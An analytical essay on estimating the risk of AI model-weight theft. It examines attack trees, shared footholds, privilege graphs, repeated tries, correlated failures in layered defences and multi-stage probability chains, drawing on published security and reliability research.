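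Several preconditions can also reinforce one another. In another of the paper's examples, a flaw with a score of 6 requires local access and a login. An earlier step that lets the attacker reach it over the network raises the score to 7.95, and one that removes the need to log in raises it to 6.33. Together they raise it to 8.77, an increase of 2.77, while the two separate increases add up to 2.28. An expert panel that considered only pairs of steps would miss the difference.

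An easier next step does not always reduce the effort of the whole route. Cheng and colleagues also give each exploit an effort score and add up the scores along a route. In their example, one route gives the attacker a login that cuts the effort of the final step from 1.59 to 1.21. Getting the login takes two steps with a combined effort of 5.08, whereas the other route needs a single step with an effort of 1. The full routes total 8.5 and 4.8, so an attacker who wants to save effort will choose the second, even though its final step is harder. Skill is not added up in this way, because the minimum an attacker needs is set by the hardest step on the route.

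Cheng and colleagues tested their method on generated networks by comparing its estimates with the share of simulated attackers who reached a chosen goal. The estimates were close to that share. Those from Frigault and colleagues' method were almost always too low, and they got worse when the networks contained more dependences. The metrics and dependences were random, and each simulated attacker was a random set of exploits, so the test supports the arithmetic but can't show that real flaws depend on one another this strongly. Cheng and colleagues knew of no public dataset with enough real attack graphs to check.

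### An experiment with student attackers

Scores describe flaws, so evidence about how attackers learn has to come from watching attackers. Researchers in Sweden and Britain began collecting it in the 1990s. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, by Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, describes a pilot experiment meant to help system owners estimate their expected losses from breaches. *Security intrusion process* (1997) describes a later experiment in which researchers invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and continuously recorded what they did.

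In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used these and similar data to hypothesize that attacks have three phases. In the learning phase, attackers know little and have a small chance of success, and any breach is mostly luck. In the standard phase, they use known methods and are considerably more likely to succeed. In the innovative phase, they have to find new methods, and their chance of success is small again.

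Within the standard phase, the breaches were statistically equivalent and the times between them followed an exponential distribution, which has a constant rate. If breaches come every four hours on average, the chance of one in the next hour is 1 − e^(−1/4), or about 22%, no matter how long ago the last one happened. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that traditional methods for modelling machine reliability might also work for intrusions.

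The constant rate is evidence that one success did not make the next likelier within a phase. If the breaches really were equivalent, a fifth breach took no less time, on average, than a second. Knowledge can still raise the rate between phases, when an attacker who has finished learning starts to breach the system much faster and continues at that rate until the known methods run out. The experiment timed breaches that need not build on one another as the steps on a route do, so it provides little evidence about preconditions or stolen credentials. It does suggest that knowledge raises the rate in a jump, and that an analyst who used one average rate for the whole intrusion would set it too high for the beginning and too low for the middle.

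The three phases probably generalise better than the constant rate. Attackers of any period have to learn about a target, and most will try known methods before inventing new ones, but the rate depends on the people and the system. These attackers were students who had been invited to attack, so fear of getting caught did not deter them as it would a real intruder. They resemble RAND's OC1 and OC2 much more than its higher classes. If AI agents put offensive operations within reach of novices, as Sperisen and colleagues conclude, the learning phase has probably become shorter even for OC1 and OC2.

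Professional groups have already done much of the general learning before an operation begins, although they still have to learn about the particular target. A state, for example, can employ people to develop new methods in advance. A phase that required innovation from the students and had a small chance of success may be routine for an OC5 operation.

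## What happens when several routes share a foothold?

An attacker who holds a foothold can start several routes from it without breaking in again. Rating each route as a complete attack counts the effort of gaining the foothold every time, which makes the combined attack look harder than it is. A foothold also lets the attacker try again after a failure, for as long as the access lasts.

### Adding up an attack tree

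Analysts often use the ANDs and ORs of an attack tree to add up the cost of an attack. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, trace the idea to Weiss, who in 1991 adapted the fault trees that engineers use for machines. They found more than 30 related methods in use. The best-known account, Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999), uses a safe as its main example. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for someone to install it badly, and these alternatives form an OR. One way to learn the combination is an AND, because the thief must eavesdrop on the owner and the owner must say the combination aloud.

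The analyst gives each individual step a cost and works up towards the goal with two rules:

cost of an OR = the cheapest of its branches

cost of an AND = the sum of its branches

In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the safe's owner pays that person more, raising the price of a bribe to $80,000, the thief switches to threats, which cost $60,000. Quadrupling the price of a bribe therefore only triples the cost of the cheapest such attack.

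These bottom-up rules are fast because the analyst visits each part of the tree once, but they are correct only if every step belongs to a single branch.

### A step that feeds two branches

Suppose a company encrypts its weights, so a thief needs both the encrypted file and the key, and can reach both from the same foothold in the company's network. The foothold costs 10, and from there the file and the key cost 2 each (the numbers are invented). An attack tree lists the foothold under both branches, so each branch costs 12 and the AND rule gives 24. The true cost is 14, because the thief pays for the foothold only once. The error grows with the number of branches. If the goal needed five such items, the rule would give 60 and the true cost would be 20.

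If either item were enough, the rule would correctly give 12. A shared step therefore causes an error in the cost only when the attacker needs several of the branches that share it. It causes an error in the probability whether the attacker needs both items or just one. Suppose the thief has a 50% chance of gaining the foothold and then a 40% chance at each item, independently. Each branch then has a 20% chance of success. Multiplying the two branches' chances gives a 4% chance of getting both items, but the true chance is 8% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4). For at least one item, the formula for independent branches gives 36%, but the true chance is 32%. With ten items the formula would give 89%, although the true chance cannot exceed the 50% chance of gaining the foothold.

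A shared step can also change which attack is cheapest. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, describe an intruder who has to pass a turnstile and then a secured door to reach an office. Distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30, and following an employee through the door costs $80. A forged badge costs $100 and opens both. The bottom-up rules pick the cheaper option at each barrier, for a total of $110, but using the badge at both costs only $100. Because the badge is the more expensive option at each barrier, a defender who compared options one barrier at a time would miss the cheapest way in.

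The $110 would be right if the badge worked only once. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg treat the two totals as two interpretations of the same diagram, so the analyst has to find out which one fits the target. The same is true of stolen credentials. The analyst counts the cost of stealing a password once if it opens two servers, but counts two thefts if each server has its own password, even if the attacker steals both with the same vector.

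RAND's list of vectors doesn't settle such questions, because its categories overlap. RAND notes that running unauthorised code is a key tool for stealing credentials, attacking supply chains and undermining access control. Succeeding at it once may therefore help an attacker along several routes that the table lists in separate rows. RAND also describes distinct vectors as often being "independent paths toward reaching the weights", meaning that a strong defence against one does not make up for a weak defence against another. It does not mean that their chances of success are independent.

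### Why exact answers become hard

The remedy is to draw the shared step once and connect it to every branch that uses it. The diagram is then a graph rather than a tree, and the calculation has to include what the attacker has already paid for. In the office example, Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg replace the two separate costs with a list of four: $0 to pass neither barrier, $30 for the turnstile alone, $80 for the door alone and $100 for both. Passing both costs $10 less than the sum of the separate costs, and this saving is lost under the bottom-up rules. However, the list doubles in length with every additional goal, so twenty goals that share steps would need more than a million costs.

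It may be possible to avoid the long list for a particular graph, but probably not for all graphs. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) proved that finding a successful attack with the fewest steps is NP-hard once branches can share steps, even if the graph contains only ANDs and ORs, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the graph's size.

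Listing every route doesn't avoid the problem either. If an intrusion has ten stages and the attacker can complete each one in three ways, there are 30 steps but 59,049 routes. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026) describes a way to turn a graph into a tree that merges routes with the same opening steps. This removes much of the duplication, but the number of routes still grows exponentially in the worst case.

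Most practical cases are easier than the worst case. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use a binary decision diagram, which takes the steps in a fixed order, branches on whether the attacker completes each one, and merges branches that leave the same possibilities open. The calculation time is proportional to the diagram's size, which can be exponential but is usually small in practice. They also show that if part of a graph connects to the rest only through its own top node, an analyst can calculate that part separately and replace it with a single value. A foothold that feeds two branches within that part then complicates only that part of the calculation. Kordy and colleagues also found running times acceptable in practice, despite the theoretical risk.

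Some measures stay correct even when a shared step is counted twice. The skill an attack requires, for example, depends only on its hardest step. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that the bottom-up rules stay correct for the minimum skill, and for the minimum time if the attacker can work on all the steps at once. An analyst can therefore use an ordinary tree to decide whether amateurs have the skill for an attack, but not whether they can afford it.

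The problem is harder when some steps must come before others. In 2022, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues had no efficient general method for graphs that have both this kind of ordering and steps shared between branches, and they left the question open. Intrusions that expand from a foothold have both shared steps and a required order.

### Attackers who remember what they have gained

Cost calculations assume that the attacker knows the cheapest route in advance. Real intruders discover the network as they go, and their next step depends on whether they keep track of the access they already have. A group at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, studied this in the 1990s using privilege graphs, a type of attack graph.

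Each point in a privilege graph is a set of privileges, such as those of one user. An arrow from one point to another means that whoever holds the first set can gain the second. Dacier and Deswarte introduced the idea in *Privilege Graph* in 1994. Some arrows come from intended features rather than flaws. On Unix systems, for example, users could list other people whom they trusted to use their accounts without a password. If Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol, Carol can reach Alice's account through Bob's, even if Alice doesn't trust her.

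*Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security* (Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche, 1996) compares the graph to a maze of rooms with locked, one-way doors. The intruder can see into the next rooms but doesn't know the layout, remembers every room already visited, and never breaks into the same room twice. The time to break each lock follows an exponential distribution, as breach times did in Jonsson and Olovsson's student experiment, so a lock with rate λ takes 1/λ on average. The intruder can work on several locks at once. With two locks, the rates add, so the first one opens after 1/(λ1 + λ2) on average.

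A foothold that opens several routes is therefore more dangerous than it appears when each route is rated alone. In one of the paper's examples, a professor's account could gain another user's privileges in about two weeks on average, although every individual route took more than four. Each route included one of two slow attacks, both of which started from the same set of privileges. An intruder with those privileges could pursue both attacks and needed only one to succeed.

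Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, tested how much the intruder's memory matters. They measured security as the mean effort an attacker spends before reaching the target, and calculated it under three assumptions:

- With total memory, the attacker considers every attack available from any privileges gained so far.
- Without memory, the attacker considers only the attacks available from the newest privileges and never goes back.
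- On the shortest path, the attacker takes the route with the lowest average effort. Ortalo and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because an attacker would need to hold all the privileges in the graph already in order to map it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the results can differ. One route to the target has two steps that each take a day on average. A configuration error then opens a second route, whose first step also averages a day but whose second averages ten.

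| Attacker | Before the error | After the error |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 2 days | 1.8 days |
| No memory | 2 days | 6 days |
| Shortest path | 2 days | 2 days |

An attacker with no memory takes the slow route half the time and then stays on it, so adding that weakness appears to triple the system's security. An attacker with total memory can return to the quick route and sometimes benefits from the slow one, so an additional route always lowers the effort an attack takes.

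Ortalo and colleagues then monitored a real system with more than a hundred workstations and about 700 users. Their software looked for 13 common kinds of Unix weakness and built a new privilege graph every day from June 1995 to July 1996, for a total of 385 graphs. The attacker in the model was an insider with the minimum privileges of any registered user. The two targets were root (the account with full control of the system) and the group of system administrators. The researchers did not ask users to fix anything, because they wanted to see how the measures responded to ordinary changes.

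| Change to the system | Target | Number of routes | Effort, total memory | Effort, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user lets anyone edit the file that lists whom the account trusts | Root | +2 | −27% | −8% |
| The same change | Administrators | +1 | −5% | +13% |
| One user's error gives nearly 600 others a means of attack | Administrators | +3,445 | Could not be calculated | +108% |
| Several changes at once, including new direct attacks on root | Root | No change | −98% | −98% |

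The same mistake by one user made the administrators' group easier to reach for an attacker with total memory, and apparently harder for one without memory. The error that exposed an account to nearly 600 others is more worrying for anyone who relies on the measure without memory, which more than doubled because most of the new routes were long. Counting routes was no better, since the number of routes to root stayed the same when the effort of reaching it fell by 98%. The shortest path changed only once for root and twice for the administrators in 13 months, so it missed most of what happened.

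Ortalo and colleagues concluded that total memory gave the most plausible results, but they could calculate it only when there were few routes. For the administrators' group, they had no figure for most of the period. The measure therefore tended to be missing when a mistake had opened thousands of routes. A later version of the study, *Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security* (Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaaniche, 1999), covers nearly two years of monitoring.

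The experiment is good evidence that assumptions about memory can reverse the apparent effect of a weakness, but it is not evidence of how long an attack would take. The researchers assigned each weakness to one of four difficulty levels, each ten times harder than the last, and called the assignments "rather arbitrary". They also had no attacks to compare with their results. Total memory seems closer to how a competent intruder would behave, since keeping a list of working passwords takes little effort, but the researchers had no data on real intruders to confirm this.

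### Repeated tries from one foothold

In the LAAS models, attackers never give up or lose access, so anyone with a route to the target eventually reaches it. In practice, an attacker with a foothold has a limited number of tries before running out of time or getting caught.

Suppose one try at a step has a 15% chance of success. The chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 80%.

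RAND's ratings apply to a whole operation, so they should already allow for repeated tries. But an expert who pictured a single try would give this step a 1 instead of a 5 (the exact figure is 80.3%, just inside the top band).

Failures can alert the defenders. If each failed try carries a 10% chance of eviction, meaning that the defenders find the attacker and remove the foothold, the attacker gets another try only after failing without eviction. The chance of that is 0.85 × 0.9, or 76.5%, each time. The chance of success within ten tries becomes

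0.15 × (1 + 0.765 + 0.765² + … + 0.765⁹) = 59%.

The defenders evict the attacker in another 34% of cases, and in the remaining 7% the attacker runs out of tries. Extra tries no longer help much, because even an unlimited number would raise the chance of success only to 64%. If the chance of eviction after each failure were 20%, the attacker would succeed within ten tries 46% of the time. Defenders can therefore nearly halve the original 80% chance of success without making the step itself any harder.

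Evicting an attacker from a foothold ends every route that depends on it. A lockout, such as an account that closes after too many wrong passwords, blocks only one step, and the attacker can still try others. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) models lockouts as a limit on the number of tries at each step and lets the attacker switch to any other available step after a failure.

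In one example from Tan and colleagues, an attacker can take a slow step that always works and lasts 2.5 units of time, or a faster one that always works, lasts 1 unit and opens 20 follow-on steps. Each follow-on step lasts 0.1 units, can be tried once and has a 10% chance of reaching the target. A successful attack of length T scores e^(−T), which is also the chance of finishing undetected if detections occur at a constant rate of one per unit of time. If an analyst draws a separate copy of the opening step for each follow-on step, every 10% chance appears to take 1.1 units, and the slow step looks best, with a score of 8.2%. An attacker who takes the opening step once and then works through the 20 follow-on steps scores 17.7%. The analyst would have underestimated this attacker by more than half, and would probably have spent money defending the wrong step.

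Tan and colleagues can find the attacker's best plan quickly when a graph contains only sequences and alternatives. They proved that the problem becomes NP-hard if the attacker may also need to complete several parallel branches, as when a thief needs both the encrypted weights and the key.

The 80% figure for ten tries assumes that the tries are independent, which is often false when the attacker repeats the same method against the same target. Suppose half of all targets have a weakness that gives each try a 30% chance, and the other half don't have it and can't be breached this way. The first try still succeeds 15% of the time, but ten tries succeed only 49% of the time, because every try fails on a target without the weakness. After nine failures, the attacker is probably facing such a target, and the tenth try has about a 1% chance. In the extreme case, where every try succeeds on 15%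 of targets and none succeeds on the rest, ten tries succeed no more often than one.

A failed try can also directly change the chances of later ones. If one employee reports a suspicious email, the next email is less likely to work. An attacker may instead learn from a failure, which makes later tries more likely to succeed and means the 80% figure is too low. Tan and colleagues rule out such learning by assuming that the chance of success never rises after a failure. Tries against ten different employees or machines are usually closer to independent than ten tries against one, but the employees may have had the same training and the machines may run the same software.

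## Why do steps tend to succeed or fail together?

Two steps can be linked even if neither helps the other. If a company installs security updates late, an intruder is more likely to get through its remote-login service and also more likely to take over its file servers, even though breaking into one doesn't weaken the other. The late updates are a *common cause*, a shared condition that makes several steps succeed or fail together. Blocking a step that supplies a password for the next makes the next step harder too, but if the steps only share a cause, blocking one leaves the other as easy as before, so the defender has to remove the cause to make both harder.

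The attacker's skill and persistence affect many steps at once. People who can find an unknown software flaw are probably also good at hiding inside a network, and a persistent group will make more tries at every step. The target's upkeep also affects several steps, because a company that neglects updates probably also neglects old accounts and backups. Shared suppliers link a smaller set of steps. If an AI developer uses one login system for its code, cloud storage and office doors, a weakness in that system makes all three easier to get into. And if one overworked security team watches everything, an intruder is less likely to get caught at any step.

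### Soft and hard targets

Suppose half of all targets are soft, so that each step against them has a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, so that each step has a 10% chance. Against any one target, the steps succeed or fail independently. Averaged over all targets, each step has a 50% chance, which is a 3 on RAND's scale.

| Attack | Soft target | Hard target | True average | Estimate from the 50% averages |
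|---|---|---|---|---|
| One route that needs all three steps | 72.9% | 0.1% | 36.5% | 12.5% |
| Three alternative routes of one step each | 99.9% | 27.1% | 63.5% | 87.5% |

Multiplying the steps' average success rates gives about a third of the true chance that the three-step route works. Half the targets are soft, and the route works on nearly three-quarters of those but almost never on hard ones. For the three alternative routes, multiplying the average failure rates overstates the chance that at least one works, because an attacker who fails on one route is probably facing a hard target, where the other two will probably fail too.

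Each success is also evidence that the target is soft. After the first success, there is a 90% chance that it is, so the second step has an 82% chance of succeeding (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). After two successes, the third step has an 89% chance. Records of such intrusions would show later steps succeeding more often when earlier ones had succeeded, which is the same pattern that would appear if each step had helped the next.

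Both errors in the table fit Ferson and colleagues' result that positive dependence raises the chance that all the steps succeed and lowers the chance that at least one does. The error from multiplying the averages grows with the length of the route. A ten-step route would succeed 17% of the time, but multiplying gives 0.1%.

A developer that knew it was a soft target would put the chance at 73%, and one that knew it was a hard target would put it at 0.1%, so the 36.5% describes neither. Some of the dependence between steps therefore comes from the analyst not knowing which kind of target the developer is. A careful inspection of the developer's systems would remove that part, but it would not show how skilled the attacker will be.

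### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers worked out much of this mathematics in the 1980s while studying whether several versions of a program are safer than one. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and the system takes the majority's answer. If the programs failed independently, a majority would very rarely be wrong on the same input. The same formulas apply to intrusions, because an attacker's step succeeds when a defence fails.

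Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. They write θ(x) for the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail on a random input is

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if practically every input is equally hard, so separate work does not by itself produce independent failures. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins under conditions that vary. If each coin has a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another, equally likely condition, each lands tails half the time. Both land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if the tosses were independent.

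The gap can be far larger when failures are rare. In one of their hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and each of the rest causes at most 10% of programs to fail. A single program fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. Using five programs cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100, but the factor would be more than 100,000 if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs, rather than the five needed under independence.

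A similar model by Hughes, which Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains and extends, is closer to the soft and hard targets. It concerns identical machines in environments that vary, and "environment" includes how well the operator maintains them. If one of two emergency cooling pumps fails to start, conditions are probably bad for both. The chance that the second also fails is

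P(second fails given first failed) = average + variance ÷ average.

For the soft and hard targets, this is 0.5 + 0.16 ÷ 0.5, the same 82% as before. Littlewood adds a counterpart to this result. A machine that has failed in one environment is probably weak, and so more likely to fail in another. For intrusions, the same reasoning applies to the attacker's skill, because a group that has broken into one company is probably capable, and so more likely to break into the next.

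Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. The variance in the model then becomes a covariance, which measures how far the inputs that tend to cause failures under one method also tend to cause them under the other. The covariance can be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than independent programs would. Suppose one defence fails against 90% of attacks of one kind and 10% of another, a second defence has the opposite pattern, and the two kinds are equally common. Each defence fails half the time, but both fail only 9% of the time, compared with 25% if they failed independently.

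### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The models show that dependence is possible, but not how strong it is in practice. The best-known evidence comes from a 1986 paper by Knight and Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the 241 outputs each program produced per input with those of a reference program.

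Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their separate failure rates if failures were independent. By Knight and Leveson's test statistic, the result was about 100 standard deviations above that prediction. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Students who had no contact with each other made the same mistakes because the same parts of the problem were difficult. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so contact between the students can't easily explain them. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle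 between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

The experiment drew years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom process, that 200 tests were too few, and that a problem with a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 they removed before acceptance.

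Knight and Leveson answered each point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than any their critics had published, although Knight and Leveson admitted that one of the comparisons might be unfair. The 200 tests screened programs for the experiment after the students had done their own testing. The short specification let the students choose their own methods, while the 64-page one in Los Angeles dictated many of the algorithms. Knight and Leveson also argued that counting identical faults is not enough, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and the Los Angeles team had not published a test of whether failures were independent. A later experiment led by NASA, in which one of the critics took part, tested this with 20 programs from four universities and reached the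 same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

Knight and Leveson claimed only to have disproved independence for their particular problem, and the reply is convincing on that point. It leaves open whether a stricter development process would weaken the dependence, and neither side had run a controlled comparison of development methods.

AI coding agents produce the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs that agents had written from the original specification, using five agent systems and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Even when two faulty programs were written in different languages, they often failed on exactly the same inputs (81 of 146 pairs). Many agents made the same geometrical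 mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and a vote easily overrules one bad program. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. A developer that has AI agents write two of its security tools separately should expect some of the same weaknesses in both.

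### Two layers of defence

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply these models to defences against attack. They first argue that probability applies even to deliberate acts. The attacker may know exactly what to do, but the defender doesn't know who will attack, when or how, so successful intrusions are uncertain to the defender.

Their main example is a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of an attack. If detector A misses a share QA of attacks and detector B misses a share QB, then

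P(both miss) = QA × QB + covariance.

The covariance is high when the attacks that A tends to miss are also the ones that B tends to miss, so the two best detectors are not always the best pair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all attacks use malware and half use stolen credentials. Detectors A and B each miss 10% of the malware attacks and 50% of the credential attacks, or 30% overall. Detector C is worse on its own, missing 60% of the malware attacks and 10% of the credential attacks, or 35% overall. Suppose also that the detectors miss attacks of the same kind independently of one another.

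| Pair | Multiplying the overall rates | Both miss, equal mix of attacks | Both miss, if attackers choose the better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9% | 13% | 25% |
| A and C | 10.5% | 5.5% | 6% |

A and C together miss less than half as many attacks as A and B, because each covers the other's weakness, but multiplying the separate miss rates makes A and B look like the better pair. The last column matters more for a developer that expects capable attackers, who can choose how to attack. An attacker who always uses stolen credentials gets past both A and B nearly twice as often as the mixed average. Choosing the method barely helps an attacker against A and C.

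Such a calculation needs figures for each type of attack, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that tests of detectors often reported only averages. With figures by type, a defender can also apply the upper Fréchet limit, which for each type is the miss rate of the better detector. The limit is 10% for A and C. For A and B, it is 30%, no better than a single detector.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to reduce the covariance. *Separation* keeps the layers apart, for example on different machines under different administrators, which at best makes them independent. *Forced diversity* builds the layers differently in the hope that their flaws will differ. *Tailored diversity* makes each layer strongest against whatever is most likely to get past the others, as detector C does for A. Any of these can fail if the layers still share something further along. For example, two well-chosen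 detectors may both be useless at the same time if they send their alerts to the same overworked team.

Identical copies of a defence add almost no protection against a flaw they all share, just as a password that opens several servers has to be stolen only once. Copies can even increase the risk if damage to one server can corrupt the whole group, because the attacker can then choose any server to attack.

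### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers often summarise common causes in a single number. The *beta factor* is the share of a component's failures that also disable its backup through a common cause. If each component fails with probability Q, the chance that both fail is roughly

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

Suppose two layers of defence each fail against 10% of attacks, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause that defeats both layers. Shared causes then defeat both layers in 1% of attacks. Each layer also fails separately against 9% of attacks, and these separate failures coincide in 0.81% of attacks. Both layers therefore fail against about 1.8% of attacks, compared with 1% if all their failures were independent.

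Shared failures matter more as the layers improve. If each layer fails against only 1% of attacks and beta stays at a tenth, both fail against 0.11% of attacks, about eleven times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently. Almost all of that 0.11% comes from shared failures, so reducing the separate ones further would help very little.

Littlewood cites hardware data that put beta between 0.07 and 0.4. For the two layers that each fail 10% of the time, that range gives a joint failure rate between 1.6% and 4.4%. He also doubts that beta is constant. If engineers remove a component's own faults more easily than the ones it shares with its backup, beta rises as the component gets better. A beta estimated from ordinary equipment would then be too low for the best equipment.

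Even the nuclear industry, which has collected such data for decades, finds these numbers hard to estimate. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a more detailed relative of the beta factor to American plants. The shared fraction varies widely with the cause. For one type of pump failure, about 1% of failures disable both pumps in a pair, but about 3.5% do when the cause is environmental, such as extreme temperatures or debris. There are also fewer new failures to estimate from. The American database recorded 32.8 common-cause failures a year from 1997 to 2001 and only 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020.

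Security teams have even less data, and unlike debris in a pump, an attacker can search for a weakness that two layers share. The attacker has good reason to, because a single discovery defeats both. Suppose past attacks suggest a beta of a tenth, and an attacker then finds a flaw in the login system behind both layers. That attacker will use the flaw every time, so until someone fixes it, both layers will fail together and the old estimate will be useless. Littlewood and Strigini similarly note that intruders may exploit newly discovered holes intensively until the defenders close them.

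Shorthill, Bao and colleagues adapt the beta factor to software in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (2022). They define a common-cause failure as one with a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that carries that cause to several components. Defenders can usually list the couplings between their own layers, such as a common vendor, login system or administrator. When an analyst is assessing the risk from a capable attacker, that list is a better starting point than the share of past failures that had a common cause. The analyst can then estimate how likely the attacker is to find a weakness in each shared item and identify which layers would fail as a result.

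## When do separate ratings overstate the risk instead?

High ratings for individual steps can make theft look more likely than it is, because an attacker has to succeed at every step of a route. If a route has five independent steps with a 60% chance each, the attacker completes it about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Each step would be on the border between a 3 and a 4 on RAND's scale, and a reader who saw five such scores could easily conclude that theft was more likely than not.

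The 8% assumes that the steps are independent, so earlier successes don't help with later steps, and that the attacker has only one way to do each step. If attackers who succeeded at one step always succeeded at all five, the chance would be 60%. If the attacker had two independent methods for every step, each with a 60% chance, at least one would work 84% of the time, and the whole route would succeed 42% of the time.

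### The dispute over long chains

Forecasters have argued for a decade about whether multiplying the probabilities of many stages gives answers that are too low. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave each a 50% chance and put Trump's overall chance at 2%. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky responded in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* after Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%.

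Yudkowsky blamed three errors for estimates that are too low. First, people multiply the overall probability of each stage when they should use its probability given that the earlier stages succeeded, or they imagine those successes but don't adjust their estimates for later stages enough. Second, they overlook other ways of reaching a stage. Third, they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can push the estimated probability of an outcome towards zero by listing more stages.

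All three errors can distort an estimate of an intrusion. Early successes suggest a skilled attacker or a weakly defended target, so an expert should give the fifth step a higher chance of success than the first. RAND's scale also encourages the third error, because the midpoint of its top band is only 90%. Ten independent steps with a 99% chance each would all succeed 90% of the time, but multiplying the midpoints gives 35%. Splitting the same route into twenty steps would lower the estimate to 12%.

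Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages and could see no likely alternative route. He admitted that it is hard to imagine a series of surprising successes and fully take in what they would imply. But he defended the method, noting that businesses use it to predict how many potential customers will get through each stage of a sale, with better results than guessing the total. Those businesses can count the customers who reach each stage, so they don't have to imagine the conditions, but nobody has such counts for the theft of model weights.

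The same argument came up again when a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages and got a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI. He said that he had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that people can intend to condition and still not do it well enough. In his example, someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels reasonable, which implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

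That chain makes disaster look likely because it multiplies the chances of success for the side trying to prevent it. A developer that gave itself a 99% chance of keeping intruders out each week would calculate a 41% chance of a break-in within a year. A long chain of guesses can therefore understate or overstate the risk of theft, depending on whether the analyst multiplies the attackers' chances of success or the defenders'. Both sides of the dispute accept the chain rule but disagree about how well people can estimate the probabilities. For intrusions, that is a reason to prefer a few clearly defined steps to a long list.

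### Detection over several steps

Every step also gives the defenders a chance to notice the attacker. If each step independently has a 15% chance of being detected, all five go undetected about 44% of the time (0.85⁵). If detection always ended the operation, the 8% chance of completing the earlier route would fall to about 3.5%.

The ratings consider whether an attacker would accept the risk of each vector, but not the risk of a whole route. Someone who would accept a 15% risk of detection might refuse the 56% risk over five such steps. However, the risk from a single use can be very small. RAND noted that each use of a secret way to break an encryption or login system makes discovery more likely, but thought an attacker could still use one 10,000 times a year.

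The 15% is close to one measured average. In the first half of 2026, the security company Picus ran more than 338 million simulated attacks on its customers' systems, and only 14% produced an alert (Underhill, 2026, *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*). The customers' defences blocked 69% of the attacks overall, but only 37% of the actions that simulated an attacker who had already logged in.

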